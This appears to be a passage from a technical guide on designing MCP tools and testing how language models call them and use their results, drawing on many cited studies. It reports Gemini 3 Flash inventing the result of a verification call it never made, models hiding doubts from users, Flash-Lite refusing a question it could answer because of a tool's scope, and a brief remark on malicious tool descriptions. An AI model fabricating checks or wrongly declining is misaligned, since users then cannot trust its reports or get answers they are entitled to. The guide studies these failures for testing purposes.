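| Right alone | Fixed, in points | Broken, in points | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 0.5 | +47 |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | +20 |
| 83% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | −4 |

The break-even point is *p* = *c* / (*b* + *c*), which is 83 percent here. In the pilot's first round, retrieval accuracy was near the top row and methodology accuracy was near the bottom row. A tester should therefore calculate the balance separately for each kind of question, because an average would hide the harm to one of them.

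Some recent tests provide enough detail to estimate *c* and *b*. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested one large model on 11,572 questions about images, first without tools and then with web search and a code interpreter. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on easy questions while giving them a related tool that none of the questions required. Pandey's test measured the effect of retrieved passages, which involves the same trade-off.

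| Test | Right alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, search and code | 57.8% | about 28% | about 17% | +2.3 |
| Paturi and colleagues, unneeded tool | 98.2% | about 29% | 36% | −34.7 |
| Pandey, ordinary search | 18.5% | 8% | 51% | −3.0 |
| Pandey, correct passage supplied | 18.5% | 15% | 42% | +4.2 |

More answers changed than the 2.3-point gain in the first row suggests. About 12 percent of all answers went from wrong to right, and nearly 10 percent went from right to wrong. Some of those changes would have happened without the tool, because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. Running the model twice without the tool would show how often this happens.

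The models in the second row mostly knew the answers, since they got 98 percent right without the tool. Paturi and colleagues suggest that the models took the tool's purpose as a limit on what they were allowed to answer. Given a weather tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to name an anemometer it had correctly identified before, and replied that it could only provide weather information. The effect varied widely between models. Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99 to 23 percent, while that of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B barely changed. A developer therefore has to measure *b* for the model in use rather than rely on a test of another model.

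The formula treats a declined answer and a wrong one as equally bad, although a wrong number can do more damage. In the pilot's early trials, ChatGPT declined 22 percent of retrieval questions and Gemini declined 80 percent. Claude with the servers declined in 3.4 percent of trials. On the three USAspending questions that the server did not cover, Claude sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer where it had previously given none. This change did not affect accuracy, so testers should count right, wrong and declined answers separately.

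### Tasks that pass the test, and tasks that often do not

Tasks that depend on current data usually need an external resource. FRED Blog's *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026) announced that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now offers an MCP connector to FRED, its collection of economic data. The US Government Publishing Office has opened a public preview of an MCP server for official publications and cites access to information newer than a model's training as a benefit.

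Tasks that use private data usually need an external resource too. *Interacting with IoT Data Spaces Using LLMs and the Model Context Protocol* (Athanasopoulou, Fotiou and Chatzopoulos, 2026) describes a server that provides sensor readings from a simulated smart city and checks what each user may see. The paper also considers having the model write queries for a person to run by hand. The model would not see the results, so it couldn't check them or use them to choose its next query. Pasting in data has the same weakness when later steps depend on earlier results.

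A model may not have learned an obscure fact, even if it is public. *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers* (Tantaroudas, Karachalios and McCracken, 2026) describes an assistant connected to records of crops, harvest seasons and dialect words on the Greek islands of Kythera and Antikythera. When a local editor corrects a record, the next query returns the new version. The tool plausibly helps, but it has not yet had a formal user evaluation, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

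A task that involves exact computation needs an external resource when the arithmetic is the obstacle. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), models with a code interpreter made fewer algebraic and arithmetic errors but more logical errors, and a smaller share of their solutions was error-free, according to another model acting as judge.

Actions, such as emailing the warehouse, always need a tool, so the first run of the diagnostic always scores zero. For the second run, the tester can give the model the facts and have it draft the request, including the recipient and the message, for a person to check before anything is sent. If the drafts are often wrong, the model would make the same mistakes with a tool, only faster.

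Questions about widely published definitions and methods often fail the test, as do general knowledge questions and some exam problems that the model already solves well. Most of the model's answers there are already right, so a tool can correct few of them and could make many worse. Advice on how to run the warehouse better may also gain little if the difficulty is judgment rather than a missing fact. When the data are short and rarely change, like the shop's returns policy, the developer can put the text in the prompt, as in the second run, and skip the server.

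## Designing the tool and its description

Once a task needs a tool, the programmer must decide five things: how much the tool does, which parameters the model fills in, what the description covers, what the result contains and what next step an error message gives the model. The examples below illustrate all five with the online shop's order server and show only the relevant part of each schema.

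### How much one tool should do

The easiest server to write has one tool for each operation that the shop's software already offers:

```json
[
  { "name": "list_orders",
    "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
      "properties": { "page": { "type": "integer" } } } },
  { "name": "get_shipment",
    "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
      "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } } } }
]
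```

To count October's unshipped orders with these tools, the model would have to page through the list, look up a shipment for every order and keep a tally in text. A tool built around the manager's question does all of this inside the server:

```json
{ "name": "count_orders",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_month": { "type": "string" },
      "shipping_status": { "type": "string" } } } }
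```

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* calls it a common error to build tools that merely wrap existing operations. It recommends building a few tools for frequent tasks instead, such as one that gathers a customer's details, transactions and notes in a single call. Mendoza and colleagues also concluded that their USAspending server should have grouped related requests into one tool, as the USAspending website does, because Claude would then have needed fewer calls.

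Small tools, however, are easier to test, and the model can combine them to answer questions nobody foresaw. The "count_orders" tool, by contrast, cannot list which orders are late. A tool that runs any database query would cover every question, but the model would then have to write each query correctly. Mendoza and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest useful set and adding a tool only when a real need appears.

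Tools that read data should be separate from tools that take actions. If one tool both counted late orders and emailed the warehouse, the host could not prompt the manager to approve only the email.

### Which parameters the model fills in

Loosely defined parameters leave the model guessing:

```json
"properties": {
  "date": { "type": "string" },
  "status": { "type": "string" }
}
```

The model might send "October", "10/2026" or "2026-10-01", and the date could be when the customer ordered or when the parcel left. A stricter schema settles both points:

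```json
"properties": {
  "order_month": {
    "type": "string",
    "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}$",
    "description": "Month the customer placed the order, e.g. 2026-10"
  },
  "shipping_status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["unshipped", "shipped"] }
},
"required": ["order_month", "shipping_status"]
```

Here `pattern` fixes the format and `enum` lists the allowed values, so the server can reject anything else. The server always leaves out cancelled orders, so the schema has no parameter for them and the model cannot include them by mistake. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has also allowed any keyword from the 2020-12 version of the JSON Schema standard, so a programmer can require, for example, either an order number or a customer's email address.

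Restricting a parameter to a list of allowed values takes up space in the context window, and the list goes out of date when the shop adds a new status. A list also becomes unworkable for thousands of products. For a catalog that large, the server can offer a search tool that looks up a product's identifier by name.

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a more radical simplification in *Evaluation Report on MCP Servers*. Ordinary database servers require the model to write a complete query in SQL, the standard database language. Luo and colleagues replaced the query parameter with one that takes a question in plain language.

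| Database | Accuracy with SQL | Accuracy with plain language | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 54.7% | 56.1% | 4.6 s, then 6.4 s |
| PostgreSQL | 58.5% | 80.1% | 5.9 s, then 12.9 s |

The modified server contains a second language model trained to write SQL, so the test compares two SQL writers as well as two kinds of parameter. This makes the PostgreSQL result weaker evidence for simpler parameters than it appears. The small gain on MySQL suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the database and the questions. The accuracy figures exclude runs that ended in a crash or a network failure.

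Hiding the SQL also has a drawback. In the examples Luo and colleagues print, the plain-language server returns the data without the query it ran, so the main model cannot check whether the query matched the question.

### What the description covers

A short description saves tokens but leaves the model to work out when the tool applies:

```json
{ "name": "count_orders",
  "description": "Counts orders" }
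```

A fuller one covers the tool's purpose, its limits and the shop's own conventions:

```json
{ "name": "count_orders",
  "description": "Counts orders placed in one calendar month, by shipping status. Leaves out cancelled orders. Use it for 'how many' questions. It does not list individual orders; use search_orders for that. Data are up to one hour old." }
```

Anthropic advises programmers to write a tool's description as if explaining the tool to a new colleague, including the special terms and formats that experienced staff take for granted. Changing the description can also correct a problem found in testing. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to its searches, which skewed the results, until Anthropic improved the description.

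Sample calls can show conventions that are hard to express in a tool's schema. A schema can define a date as a string and a support ticket's urgency as one of four levels, but it can't easily express when an urgent ticket also needs a contact number. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that adding sample calls raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72 to 90 percent in internal tests. The announcement does not give the number of tasks, and Anthropic expects little benefit for simple tools with one obvious parameter. The samples go in a field called `input_examples`, and Anthropic's *Define tools* requires each one to be valid under the tool's schema. This field is part of Anthropic's own interface and is not among the tool fields listed in the MCP specification, so a server's programmer can put a sample in the description instead.

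*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) introduced defects into tool descriptions and recorded which tool the model selected. Defects in the explanation of what a tool does had the largest effect on selection, at 11.6 percent, followed by inaccurate statements, at 8.8 percent. The test does not show how many final answers would change.

A description is text that the model trusts, so a malicious server can use one to mislead it.

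### What the result contains

A tool can return a bare number, and an output schema for it needs only one field:

```json
"outputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "count": { "type": "integer" } },
  "required": ["count"]
}
```

If the model queries September by mistake, nothing in this result reveals it. The improved version repeats the filters that the server applied:

```json
"outputSchema": {
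  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "count": { "type": "integer" },
    "order_month": { "type": "string" },
    "shipping_status": { "type": "string" },
    "cancelled_orders_included": { "type": "boolean" },
    "data_as_of": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["count", "order_month", "shipping_status",
               "cancelled_orders_included", "data_as_of"]
}
```

The result now includes "2026-09" beside the count, so the model may detect the error. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a tool returning structured data also return it as text for older clients.

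However, extra detail uses up the context window. In Anthropic's example from the messaging service Slack, a detailed result takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72, but the concise version omits the identifiers the model would need to fetch the replies to a message. The solution is a parameter that lets the model choose between the two. Anthropic also recommends returning names instead of long, arbitrary codes, because Claude retrieves items more precisely with names.

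The server can also interpret the data itself. Luo and colleagues asked a model which film won the composer Hans Zimmer a Grammy in the year he first scored a film for the director Michael Bay. The correct answer is *Crimson Tide*. One search server returned short page summaries that mentioned the film, but the model chose *The Rock*. Another returned a written conclusion naming *Crimson Tide*, and the model repeated it. The answer was correct, but the conclusion wrongly described *Crimson Tide* as Zimmer's first film with Bay, when Tony Scott directed it. A third search tool returned a wrong conclusion without its sources, and the model had no way to correct it. A server that interprets data should therefore return the evidence too.

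Differences between services mattered far more than the protocol in these tests. With the same model and prompt, the best MCP search server reached 64 percent accuracy and the worst about 10 percent. Two search tools connected without MCP scored 46 and 56 percent, and Luo and colleagues found no noticeable advantage for MCP over function calling.

### What an error message tells the model to do next

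An error code alone gives the model nothing to work with:

```json
{ "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Error 400" }],
  "isError": true }
```

A useful message names the problem and the next step:

```json
{ "content": [{ "type": "text",
    "text": "order_month must look like 2026-10. You sent 'October'. If the year is unclear, ask the user. Then call count_orders again." }],
  "isError": true }
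```

The server could instead assume that "October" means the most recent October. This would save a call and usually be right, but when it was wrong, the manager would get a plausible count for the wrong year. A server can safely correct an input without saying so only when the input has one possible meaning.

When a tool fails temporarily, its error message should give a retry limit and suggest an alternative. If the tool takes an action, such as sending an email, the message should also indicate whether the action took place, so that the model does not send the same email twice.

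### TogoMCP: letting the model write the query

The shop can foresee most of its manager's questions, but biologists' questions are too varied for a fixed set of tools. In *TogoMCP*, Kinjo, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model write its own database queries and concentrated on giving it the information to write them correctly. Their server covers 28 life-science databases in the RDF Portal, a Japanese collection. These databases store facts as three-part statements, such as "this compound, binds to, that protein". The middle part is called a predicate, and a query must use the database's exact predicate names.

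Models often invent these names. They have learned the grammar of SPARQL, the query language, but not the current vocabulary of every database, so they guess a plausible name. For ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, Claude used `cco:mechanismOfAction`, which does not exist. SPARQL accepts an unknown predicate and finds no matches, so the model may see an empty result instead of an error. Identifiers cause a similar problem. A researcher writes "aspirin", but the chemical database PubChem files it under number 2244.

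TogoMCP handles the two problems separately. For the request "Show me any compounds binding to human TP53", where TP53 is a gene linked to cancer, the steps are:

1. The model picks out "TP53" as the search term and ChEMBL as the database.
2. A search tool returns a ranked list of candidates, and the model selects the human protein, CHEMBL4096.
3. The model loads ChEMBL's schema file.
4. It writes a SPARQL query with the identifier from step 2 and the predicates from step 3, runs it, and revises it if necessary.

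In one early trial, looking up identifiers first found 75 relevant proteins, while a single SPARQL query found three.

The schema file, which Kinjo and colleagues call an MIE file, is usually 400 to 600 lines long. It describes the main types of record and their predicates, and includes three sample records, seven tested queries and a few common mistakes with corrections. The model loads a file only when it needs that database. Adding a database takes an expert two to four hours, and the file can go out of date when the database changes.

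The server also accepts some wrong parameter names. It treats `database`, `db` and `dbname` as the same parameter, which is harmless because the meaning is clear. If the model adds a filter that a search tool doesn't have, such as `organism=`, the server silently removes it and runs the search. This avoids a failed call, but the model may treat the results as human proteins only when they include other species. A note in the result that the filter was removed would prevent this mistake. When an outside service fails, the tool returns advice, for example to retry once after a short delay and then use a SPARQL query instead.

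### What TogoMCP gained

Kinjo and colleagues wrote 50 questions, ten of each of five types: yes/no, single fact, list, choice between alternatives, and summary. The questions covered the 23 databases that the server supported at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each question once without tools and once with TogoMCP. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored each answer five times, giving up to five points each for recall, precision, lack of repetition and readability.

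The average total rose from 15.10 to 18.55 out of 20, a gain of 3.45 points. Cohen's *d* expresses such a gain relative to how much it varies. Here the gains varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1.90:

*d* = 3.45 / 1.90 ≈ 1.82

The figure means the average gain was nearly twice the typical variation between questions, and it cannot be converted into a percentage of correct answers. Researchers conventionally call a value of 0.8 large.

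The totals overstate the quality of the unaided answers. Those answers contained little of the required information, averaging 1.85 out of 5 for recall, but they scored about 4.8 for both readability and lack of repetition. With TogoMCP, recall rose to 4.08. The gain in total score was largest on yes/no questions (4.22 points) and smallest on summaries (2.44). A large gain was likely because Kinjo and colleagues had excluded questions that a model could answer from its training or from published papers.

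The ablations, which remove parts of the system to see what each contributes, are more informative about design. The full system includes a detailed usage guide that sets the order of steps and limits the number of queries.

| Version | Gain over the unaided model | Evaluations in which the unaided answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Schema files and full guide | 3.45 | 1.6% |
| Schema files and a one-line instruction to use them | 3.46 | 4.8% |
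| Schema files, no instruction | 3.22 | 6.0% |
| Full guide, no schema files | 2.96 | 4.0% |

Removing the schema files lowered the score by 0.50 points before rounding. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.94, and the significance test gave *p* = 0.067, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The files probably help, but the effect could be close to zero. They added 1.48 points on choice questions, but the model did slightly better without them on single facts and lists.

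Kinjo and colleagues' results contradict their claim that the schema files are the "necessary and sufficient condition" for successful queries. Without the files, the model still gained 2.96 points by exploring the databases through trial queries. With the files but no instruction, it opened one on only 18 percent of questions and gained 3.22 points.

The full guide did not raise the average above that of the one-line instruction, but losses fell from 12 to 4 of 250 evaluations (4.8 to 1.6 percent). Each of 50 answers was scored five times, so one bad answer can account for five losses. The reported *p* = 0.036 comes from a one-sided test that treats the evaluations as independent, so it overstates the evidence that the guide prevents bad answers.

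### The judge and the tuning of the guide

A model judge may favor certain styles or answers from its own model family, and here both the judge and the answering model were Claude. To check the judge, three biologists who co-wrote the paper scored the answers to 20 questions without being told which system had produced them. They found a larger average gain than the judge did, 5.12 points against 3.48, and agreed with it on the direction of the result for 16 of the 20 questions. They agreed well with the judge on recall and precision, but almost not at all on readability.

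This check supports the main finding that TogoMCP improves answers. It does not test the smaller differences between versions, because the biologists compared only the full system with the unaided model. They may also have recognized some of TogoMCP's answers by their exact figures.

Kinjo and colleagues refined the guide using results from 150 evaluated question-answer pairs, and they do not report keeping those pairs separate from the 50 test questions. If the two sets overlap, the guide may contain fixes for the questions used to test it. This would affect the overall gain less, since the version without the guide did equally well on average, but the lower loss rate with the guide needs to be confirmed on new questions.

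Some of the guide's rules also rest on weak reasoning. It forbids more than two SPARQL queries in a row because answers that used more queries scored lower. Hard questions require more queries and also lead to worse answers, so limiting the number of queries may not help.

### Rewriting tools from records of their use

*AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair of tools. It cites a study by Hasan and colleagues that found at least one defect in 97.1 percent of 856 tool descriptions from 103 MCP servers. In that study, better descriptions raised the median success rate, but agents also took more steps.

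AT-AT, developed at Netflix, starts with records of an agent's past runs, including its tool calls, the results and whether each task succeeded. A coding agent searches the records for recurring failures and reads the tools' source code, then edits the tools' descriptions and, where permitted, their code. Its instructions are to keep existing tool names and parameters and to avoid fixes that fit only one task. An automatic check then confirms that the edited code is valid.

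Ravichandran and colleagues tested the method on simulated customer service, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They ran each new task 30 times with the original tools and 30 times with the rewritten ones.

| Domain | Original tools | Descriptions and code rewritten | Descriptions only rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 51.3% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% |

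Only the telecom gain from rewriting both was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003). The airline gain was about as large but could be due to chance, as could the small losses in retail.

One airline task shows why editing the code can help. A customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund, which the rules allow within 24 hours of booking. When only the descriptions were rewritten, the tool returned the booking date, and the agent accepted the claim. The rewritten code also returned the hours since booking, about 321, and a field showing that the 24-hour limit had passed, and the agent refused the refund. In telecom, AT-AT added a tool that finds a phone line from its number. Without it, the agent had to search through a customer's lines and stopped at the wrong one in 7 of 30 runs of one task.

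The last two columns are not fully comparable, because the descriptions-only version also received the past records in a different form. In most of the retail failures examined, the tools returned the necessary information but the model reasoned incorrectly, so better tools could correct few of these failures.

The gains may also depend on the model. When Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the process with five different models, success rose by 1.7 points in airline and 2.6 in retail, but fell by 0.8 in telecom. None of these changes was significant. This matters for a shared MCP server because its programmer cannot choose which models will use it.

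They also rewrote the descriptions, but not the code, of three MCP servers in use at Netflix. On new tasks, the number of tool calls fell by 24 to 33 percent. The number of successful tasks rose from 6 to 8 of 11 on one server and stayed the same on the other two, at 8 of 10 and 0 of 5. A language model had written the success criteria from each user's request, without a reference answer, so an answer that addressed the request could pass even if it was factually wrong.

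## Checking that the model calls the tool and uses the result well

Even with a well-designed tool, the model still decides whether to call it and what to do with the result. It can make four kinds of error, shown here with the shop's order server:

| Error | Example in the shop | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missed call | The model guesses how many orders are unshipped | No `tools/call`, on a question the model cannot answer alone |
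| Unneeded call | The model queries the database to explain the word "backorder" | A `tools/call`, on a question the model gets right alone |
| Misused result | The server returns 212 and the model reports 221 | The right value in the result but not in the answer |
| Trusted bad result | A broken query returns 0 and the model reports that everything has shipped | A wrong value in the result and the same value in the answer |

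### Finding the errors in the logs

The tester can see in the log whether the model called a tool, but must also run the model without the tool to find out whether it needed one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) makes this comparison separately for each model, because one model may need a calculator for a sum that another can do alone. The tester also needs a reference answer, because the log alone isn't enough to check whether 212 is the true count.

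Testers need to do more than count tool calls. They should match every check that the model reports with a call in the log, because a model can report a check it never ran. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was told to call a verification tool before going on, but it made no call and invented the result. An unneeded tool can also make a model fail even when the model doesn't call it. When Paturi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite such a tool, the model lost most of its correct answers. It called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials, so an audit that looked only for unneeded calls would have rated it highly.

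When a log contains many calls per task, finer categories help. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) sorts wasted calls into those that repeat an earlier one, pursue the wrong goal, use the wrong tool, or return evidence that the model then ignores. Each call gets only the first label that applies, so a repeated call whose evidence the model also ignored counts as repeated. Using the wrong tool was the most common remaining fault in every model tested.

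### How often models call a tool

Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hurdle?*, tested whether six models would call MCP tools when a question required one. Their test suite, MCPGauge, has 160 prompts about things a model could not have learned in training, such as today's weather or the details of a small company. It measures two rates:

- The unprompted rate is the share of prompts on which the model makes a suitable call without any instruction to do so.
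- The instructed rate is the share on which it makes the call when the prompt explicitly tells it to use a tool.

Song and colleagues measured both rates after one message from the user and again after a follow-up message.

| Model | Unprompted, one turn | Unprompted, two turns | Instructed, one turn | Instructed, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Claude-4 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
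| Mistral-3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Llama-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Explicitly telling models to call tools helped surprisingly little on the first turn. Qwen-2.5 called tools far less often when told to. This is odd enough that it may reflect how the test was worded or how it recorded that model's calls.

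Song and colleagues conclude that models need a "warm-up" before they recognize that a tool is necessary. But a follow-up message also gives the model a second chance and sometimes more instructions. If a call on either turn counts, a model that calls the tool 53 percent of the time would call it at least once in two independent tries 78 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 reached 86 percent, so a second chance could explain much of its improvement.

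Llama-4's perfect score is ambiguous too, because every prompt needed a tool and a model that always called one would score 1.00. Paturi and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an older model in the same family, called an unneeded tool in 76 percent of trials.

These figures describe models from 2025 and earlier. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, and measured unneeded calls as well as missed ones. In one task, models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs. Each model answered without web search, with a compulsory search, and with the choice of whether to search. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the seven models, with the share of questions on which each one searched in brackets.

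| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Free choice | Better of the first two, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so whether they searched didn't depend on the question. GPT-5.5 searched about a third of the time but scored no better than it did without search. The last column overstates what better choices about when to search could achieve, because it takes the higher of two scores for every question and some of those differences are due to chance.

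Wu and colleagues also broke down how compulsory search affected the factual accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B's answers. Of the 350 answers that were poor or middling without search, 44 percent improved, while 32 percent of the 150 that were already good got worse.

Unneeded calls are common in mathematics as well. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models averaged 0.93 calls on simple school problems and only slightly more on complex ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers called tools much more often than the open-source models in the comparison. That training may encourage unneeded calls, although the models also differed in other ways.

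*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* found that the same model can call tools too often in one domain and too rarely in another. A general instruction to use tools more would therefore improve some answers and make others worse.

### CodeCompass: a tool that most trials ignored

For *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) built an MCP server called CodeCompass that shows a coding agent which files depend on a given file. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on 30 changes to a web application with 40 source files. The prompt included an instruction to call the tool before editing anything, but the agent did not do so in 51 of 88 trials (58 percent).

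The score is the share of necessary files that the agent opened or edited, so a high score does not mean that the finished code worked. Scores averaged 99.5 percent in trials where the agent used the tool and 80.2 percent in trials where it did not. The agent used the tool on very different tasks from those where it did not, so the difference in tasks may explain some or all of the 19-point gap.

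| Where the necessary files are | Trials that used the tool | Score without the tool | Score with the tool available | Score with a keyword-ranked file list instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search finds them | 6 of 27 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 100.0% |
| Linked through a chain of imports | 0 of 30 | 79.7% | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Hidden from keyword search | 31 of 31 | 76.2% | 99.4% | 78.2% |

Nearly all the trials behind the 99.5 percent were on hidden files and none of those behind the 80.2 percent were, so the gap combines the effect of the tool with the difference between tasks. An agent without CodeCompass would have averaged about 84 percent on the mix of tasks where the tool went unused, so the 80.2 percent is largely due to those tasks.

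Comparing agents with and without access to the tool on the same kind of task shows its effect more clearly. For hidden files, access raised the score by 23 points, which is close to 19 only by coincidence. For the other two groups, access made little difference. The tool's results cannot have caused the three-point drop on import chains, because no trial there called the tool, and a drop that small could easily be chance. Across all tasks, the score rose from 82.0 to 88.3 percent with access, and was 87.1 percent with a ranked list of files in the prompt instead.

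Paipuru suggests that the agent calls the tool only when a task appears difficult. The import-chain tasks show why this is risky. Ordinary search found about four fifths of the necessary files, which may have looked sufficient, and the agent never used the tool designed to find the rest.

### A correct result can replace the reasoning

A model can also call the right tool, get a correct result and still use it badly. *From Proof to Program*, which Megagon Labs reports was accepted to the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), studied this with a code interpreter. It tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems where code helps but is not enough. For example, a model asked for the minimum of an expression might try many values and report the smallest result, without proving that no smaller one exists.

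GPT-5 then compared the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers and chose the one with fewer errors.

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Comparisons won by the solution without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

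Megagon Labs' summary of the study says that the tool raises accuracy by up to 19.3 points and that models without it win up to 41.5 percent more often on reasoning. Both figures are correct, but they come from different models. The accuracy gain is from o4-mini, whose reasoning the judge rated about equally with and without code. The reasoning figure is from GPT-4.1 mini, which won 58.6 percent of comparisons without code and 41.4 percent with it, and became slightly less accurate with code. For Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the solutions that used code.

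On average, the loss in reasoning was small. Other measures were consistent with the judge's results. Solutions written with code omitted 48.8 percent of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2 percent for solutions written without it. The gap generally widened as the number of calls rose, although harder problems may both require more calls and lead to weaker explanations. The researchers also read the solutions that their measures flagged as most suspicious and confirmed the problem in 54 percent of them. Because they chose the worst cases, this figure does not show how common the problem is overall.

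The manager may only want a correct number for an order count. But a test that marks only the final answer will miss errors in the explanation, which matter when someone will rely on the explanation too.

### When a result contradicts what the model knows

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses the term "tool-memory conflict" for a tool result that contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by changing tool results before passing them to 14 models. For example, a model asked who the German chancellor is might receive search results naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

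They measured how often a model repeated the planted error, and how often it did so on questions it had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Repeated the error | Repeated it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries written by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code that does arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models repeated implausible errors less often. When the search results contained an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, models repeated it 12.6 percent of the time. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated about half of the plausible errors. On questions they had answered correctly without search, they repeated 33 to 40 percent of them.

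A model should usually prefer a current search result to its memory, since that is the purpose of the search, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the models rely on tools too much. A model that always ignored its tools would get a perfect score on this test but fail on any question about current data. Some cases are harder to excuse because the fact cannot go out of date. All 14 models had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II.

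Failing to warn the user is a clearer fault. When models repeated an error from search or code, they warned the user in only 4.2 percent of answers. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of the warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5 percent. Yet the models' reasoning often contained doubts. When two Qwen models repeated a wrong calculation, their reasoning noted a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of runs and mentioned the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. If a provider makes the full reasoning available, a tester can search it for doubts that were left out of the answer.

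Models can also treat a result differently depending on whether it comes from a tool or the user. Six models repeated 40 percent of wrong calculations when a tool returned them, but only 2 percent when the user put the same numbers in the prompt. For search results, the two rates were about equal. A test with data pasted into the prompt can therefore miss a model's excessive trust in a calculator. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source of the result may not explain the whole gap.

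Tool errors that occur naturally may do less damage than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined tools that help models interpret images. In 309 cases, the tool was wrong and the model had already been right, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9 percent). This rate is approximate because another model decided which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of its labels disagreed on 35 percent of cases.

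Models also sometimes follow their own reasoning over a tool's output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 attempts at mathematics problems. In 40 to 60 percent of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for improving how 11 models use supplied text. Most of the methods could not handle the full range of relevant, conflicting and irrelevant text. A method that makes a model follow supplied text more closely can also make it more likely to be misled when that text is wrong or irrelevant.

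In long tasks, an agent can notice a conflict and later lose track of it. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found that agents mentioned conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of a task. Several then did little to resolve the conflict and gave a wrong final answer without admitting any doubt. The method behind this finding also works as a log check:

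1. A judge model reads the steps before the final answer and marks where the agent first recognized a conflict.
2. A program checks whether the agent then made a new call, instead of repeating an old one or running out of turns.
3. If the final answer is wrong, a judge checks whether it told the user about the remaining doubt.

Human reviewers agreed with one another on 76 percent of the conflict labels and 85 percent of the final-answer labels, so a tester should check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

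### Remedies and their evidence

The most direct remedy for missed calls is to have the scaffolding require a tool call before the model answers. In Wu and colleagues' test, compulsory search raised Mistral's score from 0.70 to 0.83, because the model never searched by choice. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.01. Since forced calls also spoiled many good answers, the shop should require one for order counts, which the model can't get without a tool, and let the model decide whether to make a call for other questions. A forced call can still contain the wrong month. Paipuru recommends forcing the first call to CodeCompass but did not test this.

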